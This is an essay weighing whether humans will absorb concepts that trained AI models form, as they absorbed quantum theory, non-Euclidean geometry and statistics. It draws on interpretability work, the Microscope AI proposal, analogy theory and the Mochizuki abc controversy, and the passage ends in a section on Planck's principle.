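# Whether past conceptual revolutions are a fair precedent for learning concepts from machines

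## The argument from past conceptual revolutions

Quantum theory, non-Euclidean geometry and statistical reasoning all struck capable people as absurd or obscure when they were new. People learned to work with them, and undergraduates now study all three. Some infer that people will also learn the concepts that artificial intelligence (AI) models form during training, however strange those concepts look at first. The inference matters for science, where models now make accurate predictions that nobody can fully explain. It also matters for AI safety, because at least one proposal for avoiding dangerous systems assumes that people can learn what a model has learned.

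The two learning situations look quite different. A student of quantum mechanics starts with a textbook. According to PBS, most students are in college by then and already have an intuitive feel for classical physics and the mathematics that goes with it. The book states the theory's central equation in one line, derives results from it and sets exercises with known answers. Students can learn to use the theory this way, though they may never get a gut feeling for it. Some teachers tell them to stick to the maths, and Max Born, who won a Nobel Prize for work on the theory's foundations, doubted that our minds were capable of grasping it intuitively.

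A researcher who wants to learn from a trained model starts with a file of numbers, millions in a small model and many billions in a large one. Unlike a textbook, the file has no chapters, definitions or exercises. The model's predictions are often excellent, but nothing in the file indicates which numbers matter for which prediction.

### What a model learns

The numbers in the file are the model's parameters, the strengths of the connections in a neural network. Training starts from arbitrary values and repeatedly makes small changes that improve the model's score on its task. Regularities that help with the task end up spread across the parameters, without anyone writing them in as rules. They show up when the model processes an input and each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations, which vary with the input.

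A feature is a pattern in those activations that corresponds to some property of the input or output. Sometimes the pattern is the activation of a single unit. In 2017 OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a unit whose activation tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, consider the name misleading, because what the unit tracks overlaps with the human idea of sentiment but probably differs from it in systematic ways.

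More often a feature is a direction. If a layer has d activations, its state is a point in d-dimensional space, and a feature is a vector v in that space. Multiplying v with the activations, entry by entry, and adding up the results measures how strongly the feature is present. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, used this picture to look for new chess concepts in AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge: information useful for a task, with the irrelevant parts stripped out. For each concept they solve

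minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to the constraints that mark out the concept,

where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute sizes of v's entries. Keeping that sum small pushes most entries to zero, which is how they turn "unit" into something a computer can check. They admit that looking only for straight directions is a strong assumption and may miss concepts that the network stores in some other way.

A machine-learned concept is a distinction or strategy that a trained model uses in its computation, whether or not people have a word for it. Many such concepts overlap with human ones, but the interesting ones are those that don't. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 surprised Lee and the commentators, and Hewitt and colleagues say that people still do not understand the general concept behind it.

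### Microscope AI

Microscope AI is the proposal that depends most on human learning. Evan Hubinger described it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), when Olah led a team at OpenAI working on interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computation. Developers would train a model only to predict, use interpretability tools to work out what it has learned, and then act on those insights themselves. Much of the field instead assumes that advanced AI will take the form of agents, systems that act in the world. Olah likes to illustrate his alternative with Google Translate. Ordinary users take the translation it outputs, but a microscope would give a linguist access to the knowledge of language implicit in the network. Olah confirmed in a comment that Hubinger's account was accurate, and credited Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen with much of the thinking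 and Nick Cammarata with the name.

This approach is appealing for safety because the model never acts. Its drawback is that nearly all of the model's value depends on a person understanding what it has learned, though Hubinger allows for using the insights "in some automated way". A researcher who can locate a feature but can't make sense of it has to go back to trusting the model's outputs.

Olah himself thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents and expected more from other uses of interpretability. Daniel Filan, reviewing Hubinger's post about a year later, wrote that Go players had learned a good deal from the moves of superhuman programs, but that he knew of no new Go knowledge that came from looking inside one. Schut and colleagues have since drawn new chess knowledge from AlphaZero's internals. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) judges current methods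 good enough for some versions of microscope AI, but adds that most scientists can't use them because the work takes expertise in machine learning, interpretability and the scientific field itself.

A worse possibility is that the model holds nothing worth extracting. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) cites work by Vafa and colleagues, who trained models on planetary orbits. The models predicted trajectories accurately, but probing them turned up no Newtonian mechanics. Even the most talented people could not extract Newton's laws from a network that never formed them. The same paper reports promising results from models of proteins, so the orbit result doesn't show that every model has this problem.

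### What it takes to absorb a concept

"Learning" a concept can mean anything from copying a move to rewriting a field, so this section uses the stricter term "absorb". People absorb a concept when they can use it correctly in new cases, explain why it works, and teach it to others without the machine.

The test of use has a precedent in philosophy. Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, adopt Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks's criterion that scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculations. If a computer found the best battery material ever made, Krenn and colleagues would not count that as understanding unless chemists could apply the underlying principles elsewhere without the computer. They judged in 2022 that AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the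 shapes of proteins, had not directly provided such understanding. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, still found no new human intuitions from it.

People can understand an explanation of a new concept and still fall back on their old habits. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that experts in the AlphaZero study understood the new chess concepts but struggled to learn those that clashed badly with accepted ideas of good play.

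*Speculative Exploration on the Concept of Artificial Agents Conducting Autonomous Research* (2023) cites a related condition about teaching from Krenn and colleagues, that an AI with scientific understanding can transfer it to a human expert. Absorption also requires that the expert then pass the concept to another person with the machine switched off. Brinkmann and colleagues designed an experiment that separately measured how well players did on a puzzle, whether the players' written accounts named the winning strategy, and whether the strategy survived among later players who had never watched a machine.

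Quantum mechanics passes on every count. A gut feeling is not among the tests, so Born's doubts don't matter here.

### The optimistic inference

With that vocabulary the argument runs as follows.

1. Quantum theory, non-Euclidean geometry and statistical reasoning seemed absurd or obscure to capable people when they were new.
2. People absorbed them anyway.
3. Machine-learned concepts resemble them: they look alien, and they work.
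4. Whatever allowed people to absorb the earlier ideas is also available for machine-learned concepts.
5. Therefore people will absorb machine-learned concepts.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which usually goes unstated. The conclusion is also vague about quantity. It could mean that people will absorb some machine-learned concepts, most of the useful ones, or enough of them before having to rely on the models that use them.

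A single good case would establish that people can absorb some machine concepts. The chess study comes close, since four top grandmasters got better at finding AlphaZero's moves, although solving puzzles doesn't show that they could teach the ideas to someone else. Establishing that people can absorb most of the useful concepts would require a count of those concepts, which nobody has for any large model, and AlphaFold is at least one difficult case for that claim. Microscope AI, as a safety plan, depends on people absorbing enough concepts in time. If training keeps producing useful new concepts faster than people absorb them, the backlog will grow without limit, even if every concept in it is learnable.

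No published work seems to state the argument in full, though some works state parts of it or reach similar conclusions. The numbered version is therefore a reconstruction.

Schut and colleagues come closest to the conclusion when they write that AlphaZero's extra knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp". They base this on their own experiment, not on history. Their sample was favourable, because they kept only concepts that they could teach to another AI agent and then tried them on some of the strongest chess players alive. This is a sensible way to find out whether people can learn any of AlphaZero's concepts, but it provides little evidence about the average concept.

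Hubinger reports that Olah, the best-known optimist about interpretability, thinks the ease of interpreting models follows a curve as they get stronger. Very simple models are easy to interpret. Somewhat larger ones are hard to interpret because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused ones instead. Stronger models get clearer again; Olah found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to read than the weaker AlexNet. Around human level, he expects the curve to turn down as models move to concepts that are "still crisp but now quite alien". Asked where AlphaGo Zero, a later Go program, would sit on this curve, he called any answer wild speculation but hoped that people could understand its abstractions with effort. On the downward slope, he expects abstractions to be extremely useful to anyone who internalises them, but to take more and more effort to understand.

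Hubinger is more hopeful about that last stretch. He thinks the decline may only reflect the use of an unaided human overseer, and that an "amplified" one might keep up. That may be true for oversight, but if the amplification comes from AI, it doesn't support the optimistic inference, because a person who understands a concept only with AI assistance has not absorbed it. Filan doubted the rest of the curve too. The evidence came from image classifiers, and a network can use simple concepts that are still hard to recover from its wiring, as neuroscientists know from studying brains.

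Hewitt and colleagues call the AlphaZero concepts "alien, but learnable", and they expect superhuman models to widen the gap between human and machine concepts. The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that there may be no better way to classify dogs and tables than the human one, so advanced systems should stay close to human concepts for such things. This reasoning doesn't apply to physics and mathematics, where people themselves keep replacing their theoretical concepts with more useful ones.

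In *The Legibility Problem*, Matthew Carter (2026) cites past revolutions, including quantum mechanics, as a warning. He follows the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who held that a new scientific framework is "incommensurable" with the old one. Carter sees little comfort in the precedent if such frameworks took generations to adopt even when people built them.

### When a precedent counts

Philosophers have worked out how to judge arguments by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the basic form: S resembles T in some respects, S has a further feature, so T probably has it too. Here S is past conceptual revolutions, T is machine-learned concepts, and the further feature is that people absorb the new concepts.

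Counting the resemblances between past conceptual revolutions and learning concepts from machines doesn't show whether the precedent is fair. The relation "has the same colour as" between swans has the same formal properties as the relation "is congruent with" between line segments. Swans of the same colour flock together, but it doesn't follow that congruent line segments do.

In 1966, the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed stricter conditions for arguments by analogy. The two domains must share observable properties, a causal relation must link those properties to the one being inferred, and the domains must not be known to differ in any essential respect. Physicists once modelled heat as a fluid. That analogy failed Hesse's conditions when they found that heat, unlike the fluid, is not conserved, because conservation was essential to the model. According to the encyclopedia, her conditions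 are too strict, partly because they rule out analogies in mathematics and partly because what counts as essential depends on what one is trying to infer.

Paul Bartha's 2010 account corrects this. He argues that the shared features must be clearly connected, in the source case, to the feature being projected, and that no critical difference may stop the same connection from holding in the target. For example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, so we might infer that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. Boxes differ from rectangles in many ways, but only the differences that break a step in the proof about rectangles matter.

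This is a problem for the optimistic inference, because the resemblance in premise 3 is strangeness, which was the obstacle to learning quantum theory. The encyclopedia has a parallel argument that microbes may live on frozen Mars because they live in frozen Antarctic lakes, even though the cold counts against life in both places. Success despite a shared obstacle shows only that the obstacle can be overcome. The argument still has to show that whatever overcame it in the past is also present in the case of mach ​concepts. The three revolutions are also all successes, and an idea that nobody managed to learn would have left no textbook to serve as a counterexample.

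### The candidate differences

Six differences, or disanalogies, come up repeatedly or follow from what has to happen for a concept to spread.

| Difference | Past revolutions | Machine-learned concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Human authorship | People devised the idea | Training produced it |
| Size | A person can survey the core of the theory | The model has millions or billions of parameters |
| Derivation | Steps lead from accepted ideas to the new one | Training supplies no such steps |
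| Compact statement | An equation, definition or rule fits on a page | A short form may not exist |
| Growth with model size | The idea holds still while people study it | Larger models may use more concepts, or stranger ones |
| Speed | Adoption could take generations | New models may arrive within months |

Under Bartha's rule each of these counts only if it removes something that made the earlier learning possible.

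Human authorship is easy to overrate, because discovery by a machine doesn't make a theorem harder to learn. But a human author did show that at least one person could understand the idea, and the author could answer questions about it. Hewitt and colleagues raise a related worry that the components interpretability researchers extract from networks are chosen without regard to what a human can learn.

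People perhaps worry too much about size. Olah imagined translating a network into readable code as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system. That would be a great deal of work, but programmers do work on the kernel, a part at a time. The lack of a compact statement is more serious, because nobody can remember and use a concept whose shortest accurate description is a list of ten thousand exceptions. Hewitt and colleagues propose coining new words for machine concepts, which would make them quicker to discuss, though they concede that a name lets people refer to a thing they don't yet understand.

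The intermediate steps that lead to a concept may matter most for learning it. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* imagines a modern physicist who turns up in AD 500 with a bag of electronics and can't explain how any of it works. The physicist has human concepts and short equations, and the audience has ordinary human brains, but the audience lacks the centuries of steps in between. Their descendants got those steps and learned the physics. Whether this precedent is encouraging or discouraging depends on whether someone can build similar steps to a machine-learned concept.

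Model size affects how much there is to learn. Hewitt and colleagues argue that exhaustively mapping a model's features and circuits scales badly to larger models, so a finished map of one model could be out of date before anyone had taught from it.

Carter expects AI to compress conceptual change from generations to "years or months". If he is right, people could be capable of learning each new framework and still always be several frameworks behind. This speed counts only against the claim that people can learn "enough in time". It doesn't weaken the claim that, given unlimited patience, they can learn some machine-learned concepts, or even most of the useful ones.

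## Historical cases: the form in which quantum theory, geometry and statistics arrived

The claim that earlier revolutionary ideas came with a human author, a compact statement and a derivation is partly wrong. To see which parts, we can compare who made each idea, how short its core is, whether it came with a derivation, what helped it spread, and how long that took.

### Quantum theory

Max Planck introduced the quantum in 1900. He accounted for the light hot bodies give off by assuming that energy comes in portions of size hν, where ν is the frequency of the light and h is a very small constant. Niels Bohr used the same constant in 1913 in a model of the atom in which an electron could circle the nucleus only on certain orbits, and the atom gave off light when the electron jumped from one to another. Bohr's rules gave the right frequencies for hydrogen, but nobody could explain why the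 other orbits were forbidden.

Until 1925, physicists worked with the "old quantum theory", which the online essay *We have in fact reverse engineered alien datastructures* describes as something that everyone admitted made no sense but that more or less worked. It worked badly for heavier atoms. Heilbron and Rovelli (2023), in *Matrix Mechanics Mis-Prized*, report that by early 1924 a few physicists had given up on orbits and wanted a theory that used only observable quantities. Bohr's circle in Copenhagen called the state of the subject *Schwindel*, a cross between swindle and madness.

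Werner Heisenberg found the way out in July 1925. He dropped the electron's position, which nobody could observe, and worked with the jumps between energy levels. Each jump from level n to level m has a frequency and an amplitude X(n, m), a number whose square determines how likely the jump is. He then needed something to stand in for x², the square of the position. Aitchison, MacManus and Snyder (2008), in *Understanding Heisenberg's 'magical' paper of July 1925*, go through his reasoning. The frequencies of successive jumps add up, so the frequency of the jump from level 5 to level 3 equals that of 5 to 4 plus that of 4 to 3. To respect this, the amplitude for each jump in x² has to be a sum over all the levels through which the atom could pass on the way:

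Y(n, m) = Σₖ X(n, k) · X(k, m)

Here Y(n, m) is the amplitude that belongs to x², and Σₖ means adding up the terms for every level k.

The product of two different quantities, with amplitudes A and B, can depend on the order of multiplication, which never happens with ordinary numbers. The product in one order contains the term A(5, 4) · B(4, 3), and the product in the other order contains B(5, 4) · A(4, 3), so the two totals need not be equal. Heisenberg called this dependence on order a "significant difficulty".

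Max Born, his professor in Göttingen, realised that the sum was the rule for multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Mathematicians knew the rule well, but Heisenberg had never come across it. Writing **q** for the table that represents position and **p** for the one that represents momentum, Born could put the core of the theory in one line:

**pq** − **qp** = (h/2πi) **1**

In this equation, i is the square root of −1, and **1** is the table with ones down the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. If position and momentum were ordinary numbers, the left side would be zero. Born could show only that the diagonal entries were right, and he guessed that the others were zero. He asked Wolfgang Pauli to help with the proof, but Pauli refused because he thought Göttingen mathematics would stifle Heisenberg's physical ideas. Pascual Jordan, who was 22, then quickly found the proof.

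The finished theory was hard to use. Pauli, who came to accept it, needed weeks of hard work to derive hydrogen's energy levels from it. In January 1926 Erwin Schrödinger began to publish a rival theory in which the electron corresponds to a wave that obeys a differential equation, which describes rates of change. Physicists already knew how to solve such equations, so they could calculate hydrogen's energy levels fairly easily. *Tensorial Quantum Mechanics* (2024) attributes the theory's rapid success to its apparent return to nearly classical ideas. Schrödinger said he was "discouraged, if not repelled" by the matrix version, but in the same year he and Carl Eckart separately proved that the two theories were equivalent, as *Historical Background as an Essential Ingredient* recounts. Textbooks by Pauli, Louis de Broglie, Heisenberg, Born and Jordan, and Paul Dirac followed in 1929 and 1930.

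### Non-Euclidean geometry

Euclid built his geometry on a few postulates. One of them, in its usual modern wording, is that for any line and any point off it, exactly one line through the point never meets the first. Mathematicians found this less obvious than the other postulates and tried for centuries to prove it from them. Around 1830 Nikolai Lobachevsky and János Bolyai, working separately, kept Euclid's other postulates but assumed that more than one such line passes through the point, and derived what followed. In the resulting geometry, the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees.

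For more than thirty years, few mathematicians took up non-Euclidean geometry, even though Lobachevsky and Bolyai had derived their theorems correctly. One possible reason is that correct proofs from an odd assumption don't rule out a later contradiction, so a reader could follow every proof and still suspect that one would turn up.

Part of the change was ordinary translation between languages. *On Hilbert's fourth problem* (2013) calls the French mathematician Jules Hoüel a major figure in the subject's history, a place he earned largely by translating other people's work. Eugenio Beltrami learned about the new geometry from Hoüel's French translations in 1866, according to *A Survey of the Development of Geometry up to 1870* (2014). Two years later, Beltrami published models of it inside ordinary geometry.

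His disc model is the easiest to picture. Its "points" are the points inside a circle, excluding the edge, and its "lines" are straight chords. For any chord and any point not on it, many chords through that point reach the edge without crossing the first chord, so they never meet it inside the disc. In this model, Lobachevsky's strange postulate is a fact about chords that anyone can check with a ruler.

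The model also needs its own measure of distance, under which lengths grow without limit towards the edge, so a traveller in the disc would never reach it. With this measure the disc has constant negative curvature. *Pseudospheres in geometry and physics* gives the curvature as K = −1/R² for a disc of radius R, compared with K = 0 for the ordinary plane and a positive K for a sphere.

After 1868, mathematicians could answer the fear that the new geometry hid a contradiction. Any such contradiction would also be a contradiction about chords in a disc, and therefore in Euclid's geometry. The *Survey* treats Beltrami's models, together with a version Felix Klein published in 1871, as the last step before mathematicians accepted non-Euclidean geometry as ordinary mathematics.

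### Least squares and regression

Statistical reasoning grew out of many separate ideas. One of the oldest still in daily use is the method of least squares, which Adrien-Marie Legendre published in 1805 in an appendix to a work on the orbits of comets. Suppose that several pairs of measurements (xᵢ, yᵢ) ought to lie on a straight line y = a + bx but, because of errors, don't quite. Legendre's rule is to choose the a and b that make

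S = Σ (yᵢ − a − bxᵢ)²

as small as possible. Each bracket is the gap between a measured value and the line, and S adds up the squares of the gaps. At the minimum, a tiny change in a or b leaves S almost unchanged. This gives two equations for the two unknowns, and Legendre pointed out that "ordinary methods" would solve them. He applied the method to measurements of the Paris meridian, as *Make the most of what you have* (2025) notes.

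Legendre had no deep reason for squaring the errors, but Carl Friedrich Gauss supplied one in 1809. *How Ordinary Elimination Became Gaussian Elimination* (2009) explains that Legendre began by minimising the errors, whereas Gauss began with the probability of getting the observed values. Suppose the probability of an error of size e is proportional to exp(−e²/2σ²), the bell curve, where σ measures how widely the errors spread. If the errors are independent, the probability of the whole set is proportional to exp(−Σe²/2σ²). This probability is largest exactly when Σe² is smallest, so the most probable line is Legendre's line.

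Gauss and Legendre quarrelled over who had first thought of least squares, but neither doubted that it made sense. Gauss claimed to have used the method since 1794 or 1795. *State space description of national economies*, an economic modelling paper that includes a short history of the method, reports his view that it was so simple that many people must have used it before him. This is a problem for the first premise of the optimistic inference, because least squares, at least, doesn't seem to have struck capable people as absurd.

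Francis Galton's discovery of the 1880s fits the premise better. He compared the heights of parents with those of their grown children, and found that the children of very tall parents were tall too, but on average closer to the general mean. It is tempting to look for a force that pulls families back towards the mean. No such force is needed. Height depends partly on influences that parents don't pass on, and those influences will usually have favoured parents who are exceptionally tall. If both generations vary equally, and one measures each height from the mean, the best prediction is

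child = r × parent

where r, the correlation, is below 1 unless the parents' heights predict the children's perfectly. Galton called the effect regression. *Its All on the Square* (2016) defines the regression line as the line that minimises the squared distances to the data, so it is Legendre's old method applied to a new problem.

Ronald Fisher's 1925 manual *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* brought this kind of reasoning to laboratory researchers, especially biologists. Fisher gave them tables and worked examples and left out most of the proofs.

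### What the comparison does to the claimed differences

| | Quantum theory | Non-Euclidean geometry | Statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made it | Planck, Bohr, Heisenberg, Born, Jordan, Schrödinger and others | Lobachevsky and Bolyai, separately | Legendre and Gauss, later Galton and Fisher |
| Core statement | **pq** − **qp** = (h/2πi) **1** | More than one parallel passes through a point off a line | Choose the line with the smallest sum of squared errors |
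| Derivation at the start | No; working rules came first | Yes, from the changed postulates | Only a method in 1805; an argument from probability in 1809 |
| What helped it spread | Matrices, then familiar differential equations, then textbooks | French translations, then models inside Euclid's geometry | Familiar algebra, then a manual with tables and examples |
| How long it took | 25 years to a coherent theory, about 30 to the textbooks | About 40 years to general acceptance | 4 years to a justification, 120 to Fisher's manual |

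The last row uses different endpoints for different cases, so it can't show how quickly such revolutions typically happen. Statistical studies of how communities adopt ideas are better for that. The row does show that these revolutions weren't quick.

All three ideas had human authors and short cores, so those two claims hold, but the claim about derivation mostly doesn't. Physicists used quantum rules for a quarter of a century without a theory that explained them, and Heisenberg's paper didn't supply that theory by itself. According to *Quantization is a mystery* (2012), he ended it by inviting a deeper mathematical study of methods he had used "rather superficially". The Nobel laureate Steven Weinberg called the paper "pure magic" and wrote that he had tried several times to read it but had never understood why Heisenberg took the mathematical steps he did.

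Aitchison and colleagues think most readers struggle with Heisenberg's paper mainly because he left out nearly all of his calculations. They filled in the missing steps for one of his examples, an oscillating particle, and the results matched standard quantum mechanics exactly. They also suggest teaching some of his approach to undergraduates. Other people can therefore build a derivation after an idea has proved useful, so the absence of derivations from trained models is a less serious difference than it first appears. Perhaps a model's users can also work out the steps later.

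Heisenberg did give his readers an exact formula for multiplying two amplitudes, though, and Born was able to recognise it. A researcher studying a network often has no such formula, only activations and a rough idea of the inputs that cause them. Working backwards from a known rule is much easier than finding the rule and explaining it at the same time. On this evidence, lacking a compact statement of the rule matters more than lacking its derivation.

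In geometry, by contrast, the derivations came decades before acceptance. Lobachevsky and Bolyai supplied proofs from the start, but a derivation helps only if the reader trusts its starting assumptions.

For statistics, the doubtful premise is premise 2, that people absorbed the idea. Fisher's readers could run a test correctly without being able to prove that it worked. Some surely understood the reasoning well enough to explain it, but others only followed the procedure. By the strict standard, which requires explanation as well as use, these others had not absorbed the concept, although statisticians as a group had. A machine-learned concept could spread in the same way, with a few people understanding it and many applying it from a manual.

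Earlier theories also changed while people were studying them. Arnold Sommerfeld's standard textbook on the quantum atom presented a system of electron orbits in 1919, but by the fourth edition in 1924 Sommerfeld had stopped using them to explain complex spectra. Anyone who learned the subject in between had to relearn it. The atoms themselves didn't change, though, and because hydrogen gave off the same light in 1925 as in 1900, earlier measurements were still good. With AI the object of study changes too, since a new model may represent the same task differently.

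### Translation into familiar terms

Quantum mechanics and non-Euclidean geometry each came into wide use just after someone matched the new theory's terms with things people already knew how to handle, so that its strange statements became ordinary ones. Readers only had to trust the matching and reason as they always had, even if the new idea didn't feel natural.

Beltrami's disc is the clearest example because the translation is complete. "Line" becomes "chord", and each postulate becomes a statement about a circle that readers can check.

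In quantum mechanics it took two rounds. Born matched Heisenberg's sums with matrices, which was a great help to mathematicians but less so to physicists, because few of them were used to matrices. The wave theory, once Schrödinger and Eckart had proved it equivalent, gave physicists a version in terms they knew. In that version position and momentum become things one does to a function f(x). Position multiplies f by x. Momentum takes the rate of change of f, written f′, and multiplies it by h/2πi. Applying them in the two possible orders and subtracting gives

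(pq − qp) f = (h/2πi) · [(xf)′ − x f′] = (h/2πi) · f

The last step uses only the product rule from school calculus, (xf)′ = f + x f′. The equation that Born had to guess, and that broke the rules of ordinary multiplication, is now an exercise for a first-year student. Students still have to accept the strange idea that momentum is a rate of change, but they can now calculate with it and check the answer, as the first test of absorption requires.

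Astronomers hardly needed such help with least squares, since they already knew the algebra it used. But its spread to biology did depend on similar help from Fisher's examples, which let a research worker match a new problem with a solved one and copy the calculation.

Translation has drawbacks, and quantum theory is a good example. *The Development of Elementary Quantum Theory from 1900 to 1927* (2016) argues that Schrödinger's equations made calculation easier but understanding harder, because smooth waves suggested continuity and determinism in a theory about jumps and chance. In his part of Heilbron and Rovelli's paper, Rovelli makes a similar complaint and imagines a history in which physicists did without the wave. Not every physicist would agree, since the meaning of the wave function is still disputed.

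Beltrami's other model, the pseudosphere, had a smaller problem of the same kind. It is a curved surface in ordinary space on which the shortest paths behave like Lobachevsky's lines. *Did Lobachevsky Have A Model Of His "imaginary Geometry"?* (2010) points out that it represents only a finite region of Lobachevsky's plane. A reader who took the surface for the whole geometry would have been wrong about everything outside that region. The name "sentiment neuron" could similarly lead a reader to mistake part of what OpenAI's unit does for all of it.

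### Whether translation needs a human author

In these cases the original authors contributed surprisingly little to the translation. Heisenberg was alive to answer questions, but he couldn't have explained that his rule was matrix multiplication, because he didn't know. Lobachevsky died in 1856 and Bolyai in 1860, so neither could help Beltrami. Born and Beltrami relied on a text and on knowing enough about another field to see what the text resembled.

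*We have in fact reverse engineered alien datastructures* responds to a parable in which people find an alien computer and struggle to work out what it does. It argues that physics is such a computer, though one without an author, and that people have decoded it remarkably well, mainly by tinkering. They adjusted old models, collected data, noticed what didn't fit, and kept rough ideas that worked even when nobody could justify them. The essay also argues that the order of discovery matters little in physics, since people who start from waves or from particles end up with the same theory. It concludes that interpretability, which now looks like a collection of partial results, could mature in the same way and is in some respects already past the stage of the old quantum theory.

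The essay offers an improved form of the optimistic inference. It compares a person facing a neural network to Planck or Heisenberg rather than to a student. They had no textbook, only tables of measurements that no one had written to explain anything to a reader. By this comparison, the lack of a human author is no obstacle to learning concepts from the network.

The essay, which calls its own account "somewhat cartoonish", credits Heisenberg and Sommerfeld with turning the numbers into a matrix. It was Born who made that step, and he could make it because his training differed from Heisenberg's. The error matters here because tinkering produced the rule, but it took a second person with different knowledge to recognize what the rule was.

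Readers who replied to the essay raised better objections. One argued that physics is easy because data are almost unlimited and theories are easy to verify, so even people with bad starting assumptions get corrected. Someone replied that research on neural networks has even more data and even easier verification. That seems right as far as it goes, since a researcher can run a network as often as needed, record every activation and change any connection, which nobody in 1925 could do to an atom. The same person granted that networks are messier and less open to elegant mathematics.

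Another reader attributed the success of physics to compositionality, which means that understanding the parts lets you understand the whole. The comment quotes Jules Hedges, who points out that scientists understand single neurons in the brain well but groups of them poorly. If neural networks are like brains in this respect, researchers could explain thousands of features individually and still be unable to explain what the model does. This objection weakens the analogy more than the missing author does, and only measurements on actual models can settle it.

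Mathematics already offers a small example of a person translating a machine's work. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports that Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University says he has condensed the argument of a 49-page paper by an OpenAI model into half a page. This is only one result, by his own account, and Radziwiłł, like Born, had an explicit text to read, because the model had written its argument in the language of mathematics. It still shows that a translator can start from a text without a human author.

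### The missing failures

Quantum theory, non-Euclidean geometry and statistics are on the list because people learned them. They were not drawn at random from all the strange and useful ideas people ever proposed, so three successes out of three is not impressive. If people had learned only these three out of thirty such ideas, the list would look the same.

Even the successes may have depended on luck. Heilbron and Rovelli think we cannot know whether matrix mechanics would have stalled if the wave theory had not unexpectedly appeared. Beltrami might never have seen Hoüel's translations. If either event had not happened, one of the standard examples might have taken decades longer or might now be little known.

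A recent case may be one of the missing failures. In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, a mathematician at Kyoto University, claimed to have proved the abc conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. The conjecture concerns positive whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. Let d be the product of the different prime numbers that divide a, b or c. For 1 + 8 = 9 the primes are 2 and 3, so d is 6, and c is larger than d. Such triples are unusual. In the form that O'Neil (2012), in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, gives, the conjecture is that for every ε > 0, only finitely many triples satisfy

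c > d^(1+ε)

The abc conjecture can be stated in one line, but Mochizuki's claimed proof rests on inter-universal Teichmüller theory, a large theory he developed himself. Other number theorists couldn't follow it. Within months, O'Neil argued that an argument becomes a proof only when it convinces other mathematicians, and that the author is responsible for convincing them. Nobody has that responsibility for a concept inside a trained network unless a researcher takes it on.

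In 2018 the German mathematicians Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported a flaw in Mochizuki's proof that they considered fatal. The dispute centres on the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12 in his third paper. Mochizuki rejected their criticism. In April 2020 the university announced that a journal would publish the proof. The blog post *Latest on abc* called this very odd, since Mochizuki was the journal's chief editor and experts still stood by their objections. Kiran Kedlaya, a number theorist who had spent years trying to check the work, saw little change in the community's opinion since 2018.

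Mochizuki has supporters, and an essay in *Inference* argues that his theory settles the conjecture. Joshi (2025), in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, thinks that Mochizuki's proof is incomplete because it never properly shows that certain mathematical structures exist in large numbers. But he also thinks that Scholze and Stix were wrong to conclude that they can't. He tries to translate these structures into familiar terms by defining them with a kind of function that number theorists already study. According to Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie*, most specialists still regard the conjecture as open and the theory as faulty, and hardly anyone will now discuss it in public.

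The most careful recent attempt to understand the theory is Project LANA, whose members want to write the argument in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. ZEN University's *ZEN Mathematics Center Announces New Project LANA* (2026) lists five core members, including Kedlaya, two leaders of an earlier project that checked a difficult proof of Scholze's, and Yuichiro Hoshi from Mochizuki's own institute. They had worked on the theory for over a year, at workshops and retreats in four countries. ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) reports that in July 2026 many of them still found the step to Corollary 3.12 unclear. The project suspended judgement because its members could not yet tell whether the proof has a gap or they don't understand the theory deeply enough.

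If the step is a real gap, Mochizuki's proof is not a counterexample to the optimistic inference, because people can hardly be blamed for not absorbing an argument that fails. If the step is sound, the case is quite damaging to that inference. Mochizuki is human and alive, and he was still answering critics in writing thirteen years after his announcement (Mochizuki, 2025). The theorem has a compact statement, he claims to have given a full derivation, and able people have tried hard to follow him. Even so, most of the field has not absorbed the theory.

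Machine-learned concepts can be easier to check than Mochizuki's theory, because people can test a model's predictions without understanding how the model makes them. Experts can't tell whether Mochizuki's theory works until they understand it. Physicists could test the old quantum theory's predictions too, which gave them a reason to persist for 25 years with rules that made no sense to them.

Fourteen years is also too short a time to call Mochizuki's theory a permanent failure. In 1844, fourteen years after Lobachevsky and Bolyai, someone could reasonably have called non-Euclidean geometry a failed idea. Beltrami's models were still 24 years away. This is somewhat encouraging for the hope that people will eventually learn strange concepts from machines, but a developer who wants to use microscope AI in place of an agent can't wait that long for someone to make the concepts understandable.

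## Measured rates: how long scientific communities take to adopt new ideas

The histories of quantum theory, geometry and statistics can't establish a typical rate of adoption, but researchers have measured adoption across thousands of scientists and millions of papers. Their results suggest that people are more willing to change their minds than Max Planck thought, but are less encouraging about how much a field can take in at once.

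### Planck's principle

Planck, who introduced the quantum, came to believe that a new scientific truth gains acceptance because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. This view, often shortened to "science advances one funeral at a time", is called Planck's principle.

If Planck was right, a field can adopt an idea only as fast as it replaces its members. Suppose careers last 30 years, recruitment is steady, every newcomer adopts the idea, and no veteran does. Then half the field will use the idea after 15 years, and all of it after 30.

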